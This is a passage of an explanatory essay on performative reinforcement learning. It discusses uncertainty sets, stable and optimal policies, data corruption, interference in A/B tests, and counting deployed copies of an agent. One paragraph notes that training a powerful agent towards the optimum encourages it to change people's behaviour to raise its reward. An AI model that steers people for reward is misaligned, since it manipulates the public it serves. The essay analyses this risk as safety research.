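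The guarantee depends heavily on the horizon. If γ is 0.99, the highest possible total is 100 points, and the same e of 0.05 could reduce it by up to 71 points by Lobel and Parr's formula. The simpler bound gives 247.5, which is more than the highest possible total and so sets no limit. Capability therefore matters indirectly, because developers tend to give longer tasks to more capable agents. Even if such an agent changed its environment no more than a less capable one, its guarantee would be much weaker.

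### Larger sets

The simplest remedy is to draw a larger set from the start. For the delivery vans, the cost is easy to calculate.

| Share the set must cover | Radius needed | Guaranteed points (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.002 | 9.91 |
| 25% | 0.05 | 8.16 |
| 50% | 0.1 | 6.90 |
| 100% | 0.2 | 5.26 |

A developer who wants a guarantee that holds under full adoption can promise only about half of the maximum, even if the planner later turns out to have no effect on traffic. The policy itself may also get worse, because one that prepares for the worst city in a large set may do poorly in an ordinary one.

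An agent that learns from what it sees can avoid some of this loss. In an example from Grand-Clément, one action leads to a good state and another to a bad one, and the agent does not know which is which. With γ at 0.9, the best fixed rule is to toss a coin each time, which guarantees 2.37 points. An agent that tosses a coin once, sees where it ends up, and then always picks the action that leads to the good state guarantees 4.29. This works because the adversary cannot swap the two actions afterwards, which people adapting to the agent could do.

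The example also shows why researchers tend to avoid complicated sets. In general, the best policy may depend on everything that has happened so far, which makes it hard to find and store. Researchers usually simplify the problem by letting the adversary choose the probabilities for each state and action separately. This allows efficient algorithms, but the set then includes implausible cities. When cars move from the river road to the ring road, the river road gets faster and the ring road gets slower, but the adversary may slow down both.

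### Sets that depend on the policy

A single set must be large enough for the boldest policy developers might choose. They could instead give each policy its own set. In the illustrative model at full adoption, a planner with a d of 0.4 needs a radius of 0.2. A cautious planner with a d of 0.1 needs only 0.05, and its guarantee rises from 5.26 points to 8.16. The developers can then weigh the benefit of a bolder policy against its weaker guarantee.

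Jia, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Performative Optimization*, centre the set on the conditions they expect each decision to produce. This could give a more accurate guarantee than a set around the old conditions, but developers must estimate how the environment would react to every decision they consider. They will often have to guess, because their records come from a world without the agent. If the guess is wrong by more than the set's radius, the guarantee fails, as it would with a fixed set.

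Policy-dependent sets are also harder to compute with. *Optimization under Decision-Dependent Uncertainty* (Nohadani and Sharma, 2016) studies problems with linear goals and constraints in which the decision shifts the flat sides of the uncertainty set. With a fixed set of this shape, such problems are easy to solve. When the set depends on the decision, they become NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves them quickly in every case.

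Jia and colleagues avoid this problem by repeating two steps. They build the set around the effects of the previous decision, then find the best decision for that set. Existing software can solve the problem in each round. Under conditions that include a limit on sensitivity, the decisions converge, and their distance from the limit shrinks by at least a constant factor each round. In simulations where people altered their data to get a better result from a classifier, the method converged faster and did better on new data than a version without uncertainty sets.

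### Retraining towards a stable policy

*Performative reinforcement learning*, a framework that Mandal and colleagues introduced in 2023, also centers on alternating changes to the policy and the environment. They model both the transition probabilities and the rewards as functions of the deployed policy. After each deployment, the developers collect new data and train the best policy for the changed environment. If the policy stops changing, it is *performatively stable*, meaning that it is already the best response to the environment it has produced.

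Mandal and colleagues proved that the process converges if the environment changes smoothly and the training includes enough regularisation, here a penalty that pushes the agent to spread its visits evenly over states and actions. For an environment with two states, two actions, fixed rewards, a γ of 0.9 and a sensitivity of only 0.001, their theorem requires a penalty of at least 42,000 points for every policy, although no policy can earn more than 10 points in rewards. Such a penalty would determine the agent's behaviour almost entirely. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so retraining may converge with a much smaller penalty, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

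#### Why a stable policy can be a bad one

An example in the same paper has two actions, which could stand for two roads. If the agent takes the ring road with probability θ, the reward per trip is 0.5 − 0.2θ on the ring road and 0.5 + 0.2θ on the river road. The river road has the higher reward whenever the agent uses the ring road at all, so retraining moves all trips to the river road. Both roads then have a reward of 0.5, and the policy is stable. An agent that sent a quarter of its trips along the ring road would get an average reward of 0.525. Retraining either never reaches this policy or immediately moves away from it, because each round treats the current rewards as fixed.

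The loss in that example is small, but the definition doesn't limit its size. Each round of retraining ignores the response term in Trivedi and colleagues' Proposition A.4. So a booking agent that retrains every month finds each time that holding one more spare table per customer would help at the current level of overbooking. It holds more tables, the restaurants overbook more, and the cycle may continue until some outside limit stops it, with fewer customers seated than at the start.

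Stability also does not guarantee safety. It means only that no other policy would earn more reward in the same environment. If the reward leaves out harm to residents of a quiet street, the stable policy can harm them indefinitely. Each round of retraining requires a real deployment, so people live with the intermediate policies while the developers wait for the process to settle.

#### Optimal policies

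*Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) presents an algorithm for finding the policy that earns the most reward once the environment has responded. Stability is neither necessary nor sufficient for a policy to be optimal in this sense. The algorithm estimates how a small policy change would affect the reward, including through the environment's response, and adjusts the policy accordingly. It is the first method proved to reach an optimal policy in polynomial time.

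The proof requires that the environment respond smoothly, that every state come up often enough, and that regularisation be strong enough to outweigh the environment's response. If the environment reacts too strongly for that, the algorithm may miss the optimum by an amount that grows with the environment's sensitivity. In practice, the developers would also have to try slightly different policies and wait for the public to react to each.

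An optimal policy raises its own safety problem because it exploits the agent's influence. This hardly matters for an agent with little performative power, since the 4LP bound of Hardt and colleagues limits what it can gain by steering people. But training an agent with high performative power towards the optimum encourages it to change people's behaviour whenever doing so increases its reward. Whether this is acceptable depends on the reward, and developers cannot use a convergence theorem to check whether they have chosen a good one.

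#### Corrupted data and abrupt responses

Retraining uses data from the public, some of whom may try to sabotage it. In *On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Pollatos, Mandal and Radanovic (2025) study an adversary who replaces a fraction of the data with arbitrary values, as someone with many fake accounts might do to a recommendation system. Their version of retraining still ends near a stable policy, with an error proportional to the square root of the corrupted fraction. The error therefore only doubles when the corrupted fraction rises from 1 to 4 percent, though the first percent of corruption adds more error than any later one.

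Most of these results assume that a small change of policy causes a small change in the environment, but drivers and competitors do not always respond this way. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) replaces this assumption with a weaker one, that every policy's environment lies within an L1 distance ε_P of a single reference environment. Within that range, the environment may change abruptly even when the policy changes only slightly. A fixed uncertainty set imposes the same requirement. In the paper, the agent learns a mixture of policies and picks one at random for each run.

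Mandal proves that the mixture approaches stability up to an error of

γε_P/(1 − γ)³.

With γ at 0.9 and a range of 0.05, the theorem allows an error of up to 45 points. No policy can earn more than 10, so the guarantee is not useful. To bring the error bound below 1 point, the range must be about 0.0011, which in the illustrative model means a share of 0.6 percent. Better algorithms may reduce the error. Mandal also shows that a learner with limited data cannot avoid some error, but for the same range the proof establishes a minimum of only 0.06 points.

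Without any assumption about the environment, Mandal can still guarantee *local* stability, which roughly means that no small adjustment would help. This guarantee may be weak. Suppose an agent must survive a game of ten steps, choosing between two actions at each. Before the game, an opponent tosses a coin to decide which action is safe throughout. The other action fails 10 percent of the time. An agent that chooses at random at every step has a 60 percent chance of surviving, and changing its choice at any single step makes no difference. The random policy is therefore locally stable, even though using one action for all ten steps would raise the chance to 67 percent.

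### What to limit

Someone who accepts the strong capability claim will not trust a guarantee for a sufficiently capable agent, however few people use it. They will want a limit on capability. The deployment claim suggests a limit on share, which the authorities or the company could raise in steps if tests at each step go well. A joint limit would cap the product of k, s and d.

In the illustrative model, a limit on share can protect a guarantee at every level of capability. Because d is the L1 distance between two sets of probabilities, it cannot exceed 2. With k at 0.5, the guarantee holds for any policy with a share of up to 5 percent. But if people respond more sharply to more capable systems, as Trivedi and colleagues expect, k rises with capability and the safe share shrinks. Such a limit also keeps a useful system from most of the people it could help.

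A limit on capability, unlike a limit on share, would stop some discoveries that spread by copying. A model that cannot break a signature scheme produces no attack to publish. But the limit has serious drawbacks. It would hold back an excellent weather model that has no effect on the weather, and it would have allowed Knight Capital's router. Laboratories can also control what they release about discoveries, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with their cryptographic findings in December 2026.

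A joint limit wastes less. With k at 0.5 and a radius of 0.05, an operator could serve every driver in the city if the planner sent between 45 and 55 percent of them along the river road, keeping d at 0.1 or less. An operator could also try something much bolder with a few percent of drivers. Requiring a person to approve each action, or updating recommendations less often, might lower k and allow a larger share of drivers.

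A joint limit is hard to set because one of its terms, k, can't be measured before release. Developers can find d by running the policy on recorded situations, and they can find s by counting users. But they can learn k only by watching how the environment responds, so they have to test again as use grows. Suppose they expected a change of 0.02 at a share of 10 percent and measured 0.04. Then k is at least 1 rather than 0.5, and the largest safe share is at most 12.5 percent rather than 25. Repeated testing can still fail if the response has a threshold. In the Italian traffic simulations, the effect on the number of roads in use changed direction as adoption grew, so predictions based on early measurements would have had the direction wrong.

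### What a trial on 1 percent of users can miss

At a share of 1 percent, the illustrative planner changes the transition probabilities by at most 0.002, a hundredth of its effect at full adoption. Suppose trips ran late 10 percent of the time before the release and 10.1 percent of the time after it. The developers would need about 720,000 trips from each period to distinguish this rise from chance. They would need only about a hundred from each to detect a rise from 10 to 20 percent, the largest possible at full adoption.

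More data would not solve the problem if the developers compare users with non-users, as trials normally do. Both groups drive on the same roads, so if the planner makes traffic worse for everyone, it delays both groups alike, and comparing them will not reveal the delay. The trial may even make the planner look better than it would at full scale, because it sends only a few drivers down the quiet streets.

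Statisticians call this problem *interference*, meaning that one person's treatment affects another person's result. *Causal Inference under Interference through Designed Markets* (2025) discusses an experiment in Chile that gave families information about school quality. A few informed families can apply to better schools and get in. If every family has the information, more of them compete for the same places and the chances of admission fall. We therefore can't infer from the average effect in the trial what would happen if everyone were informed.

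#### Fees on Airbnb

*Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Experiments Using Cluster Randomization* (Holtz, Lobel and colleagues, 2025) measured the size of the error in a real market. Airbnb, a site where people rent out homes, tested higher fees on some hosts. The researchers grouped similar listings into clusters. In a quarter of the clusters, they randomly decided for each listing whether its host would pay the higher fee. In the rest, all listings in a cluster got the same fee.

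When individual listings were randomly assigned to fees, the higher fee appeared to reduce bookings by 0.345 per listing. Assigning whole clusters of listings instead made the estimated loss 19.76 percent smaller, a difference of about 0.07 bookings per listing. The likely reason is that listings compete for guests. A guest who turns away from a listing with the higher fee may book a similar one nearby, which counts as a loss for one group and a gain for the other. If every host paid the higher fee, the guest would have no cheaper listing to switch to. Copying among hosts is a less likely explanation, since only 13.3 percent of them searched for specific dates in their own area in a month.

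Clusters cannot separate rival listings completely, so the true error was probably larger than 20 percent. Holtz and colleagues cite earlier work in which such trials overstated an effect by up to 100 percent. Their own experiment tested a fee rather than an AI agent, and it exaggerated an effect instead of hiding one. Both errors occur because the people outside the trial share a market with the people in it. A trial of an agent that set prices for hosts would have the same problem.

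#### Testing again as use grows

Han, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Interference in A/B Testing with Increasing Allocation*, describe a trial at the professional network LinkedIn in which the estimated benefit of a new feature shrank as the company gave it to more participants. They think competition is a plausible cause. The feature helped each participant do better against the others, but that advantage faded as the others got it too. In social networks the estimate may grow instead, since people comment more when their friends do.

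To check whether such a change is real, Han and colleagues look at participants whose own treatment stayed the same from one stage of the rollout to the next. If their results move with the number of competitors or friends who have just received the feature, there is interference. Experimenters don't need to know how the interference works to run the test, though a good guess makes it more sensitive. LinkedIn screens all its marketplace experiments with these methods. The test detects interference but does not measure how far the environment will have moved at full scale, so it is better suited to deciding when to pause a rollout than to calculating a safe share.

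Better designs exist, but each has drawbacks. Randomising whole clusters or cities leaves far fewer units to compare, so the results are less precise. A company can instead switch the whole market back and forth between the old and new systems, but users get an inconsistent service, and effects from one period carry over into the next. Such carryover is a particular problem if people learn from an agent, because they keep what they learned when the company switches it off. *Two-Sided Prioritized Ranking* (2025) adds that showing users different prices for the same item can anger them. In 2000 Amazon had to apologise and pay refunds after testing DVD prices this way.

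### Counting copies together

Suppose 25 delivery companies each account for 4 percent of a city's traffic and all license the same route planner. With k at 0.5 and d at 0.4, each company on its own changes the transition probabilities by at most 0.008, well inside a set with a radius of 0.05. Together, the companies change them by up to 0.2, four times the radius. All 25 guarantees could therefore fail at the same time, even if each company has a correct proof for its own vans.

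Mandal's framework for several agents reflects this, since the environment responds to all the policies together and not to each one separately. In the illustrative model, the total effect is the sum of the companies' departures from past behaviour, counting both size and direction, with each weighted by the company's share. Copies of one planner all depart in the same direction, so their effects add up in full. If half the companies used a planner that favoured the ring road as strongly as the others favoured the river road, the two departures would cancel and total traffic would stay as it was.

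Different products therefore count for less than identical copies, but rarely for nothing, because Ross and colleagues found that capable models resemble each other. Unless someone has shown that two agents tend to act differently, it is more cautious to add their shares together.

Somebody also has to count the deployed copies. A delivery company knows its own share but usually not which software its rivals use. The supplier can count the copies that run on its own servers, but not those that customers download and run themselves. The count also has to be local, as the case of the German petrol stations showed.

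Identical copies also change together. When the supplier releases an update, d can double overnight for every van in all 25 fleets. A share that was safe with the old version may then be twice what the guarantee allows, even though no company has added a van.
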